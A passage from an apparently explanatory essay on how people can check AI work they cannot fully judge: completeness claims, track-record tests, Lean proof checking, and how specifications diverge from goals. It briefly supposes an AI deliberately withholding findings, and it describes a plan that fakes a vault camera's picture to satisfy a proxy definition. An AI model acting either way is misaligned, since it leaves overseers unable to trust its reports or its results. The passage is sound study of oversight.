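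One critic of the essay pointed out that a reviewer can usually check an AI's claim that an analysis has overlooked something, but can't confirm its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that, unless the AI is deliberately holding back, research into making AI more capable faces the same difficulty, so alignment is at no special disadvantage. But researchers who overlook an idea for a faster algorithm lose some efficiency and can try again, which may not be possible after overlooking a danger.

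Process-focused evaluation also has a gap. A good record on questions with known answers is useful only if it predicts performance on questions without them, and Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can measure this directly without being able to judge those questions too. They suggest testing it where someone else has the answer. Non-experts could use AI to assess work that experts can already judge, or an AI could tackle research problems that people solved after its training data ended. Good results would give people good reason to trust AI on problems a little beyond them, but less reason to trust it on problems for which nobody has the concepts.

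### Proofs that a computer can check

People can trust some mathematical proofs that they don't understand, because a program can check each step. AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's examples, writes proofs of this kind.

Lean is a widely used program that checks mathematical proofs. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or basic axioms. The proof's length, confident tone or unfamiliar concepts don't affect the result, so someone who couldn't follow a single page can still rely on it. Human checking is less dependable. For instance, an early version of the paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of its current authors later found and fixed the error.

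People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean's standard mathematics library, dividing by zero gives zero, a convention that saves writing out exceptions. If someone asks for a proof that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, Lean will accept x = 0, though most people would say there is no such number. A statement can also contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so even a flawless proof of it shows nothing of interest.

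Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much quicker than reading a proof, but it takes expertise. In *FormalAlign* (2024), experts took about three hours to check whether 80 formal statements matched the originals in ordinary mathematical language, or a little over two minutes each. The definitions behind a research result can take far longer to check. Even so, with a proof checker, people only need to check the statement and definitions, which some people can do even if no one could check the proof.

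Lean also can't determine whether a result matters. Suppose an AI finds a new method for breaking a kind of encryption, and Lean verifies a proof that the method works. People would urgently want to know whether it endangers real communications. The proof alone wouldn't show this, because the answer depends on which systems people use, how those systems work and how quickly others could improve the method.

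Mathematicians also value proofs that explain why a result is true, so a correct proof that nobody can follow may lack much of what they wanted.

Few real-world outcomes can be checked the way Lean checks a proof. A theorem's definitions describe its objects completely, but nobody has written down all the ways a new hospital rota affects patients and staff. A manager could turn part of the goal into a precise rule, such as "no patient waits more than four hours", and a program could prove that the rota satisfies it. But the proof would rely on forecasts of how many patients will arrive and how long each will need, and these could be wrong. The rule is also only a proxy for the goal, and a rota might satisfy it by rushing the sickest patients.

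Partial checks are still useful. A program can confirm that a firm's accounts balance or that software never reads memory it shouldn't, which frees people to think about the rest. But the method doesn't extend to everything people care about, as the vault example shows. To prove that a plan keeps the diamond safe, somebody would have to define "the diamond is in the vault" in terms that a computer can test. If the definition refers to what the camera shows, a plan that fakes the picture satisfies it, so even a correct proof wouldn't establish that the diamond is safe.
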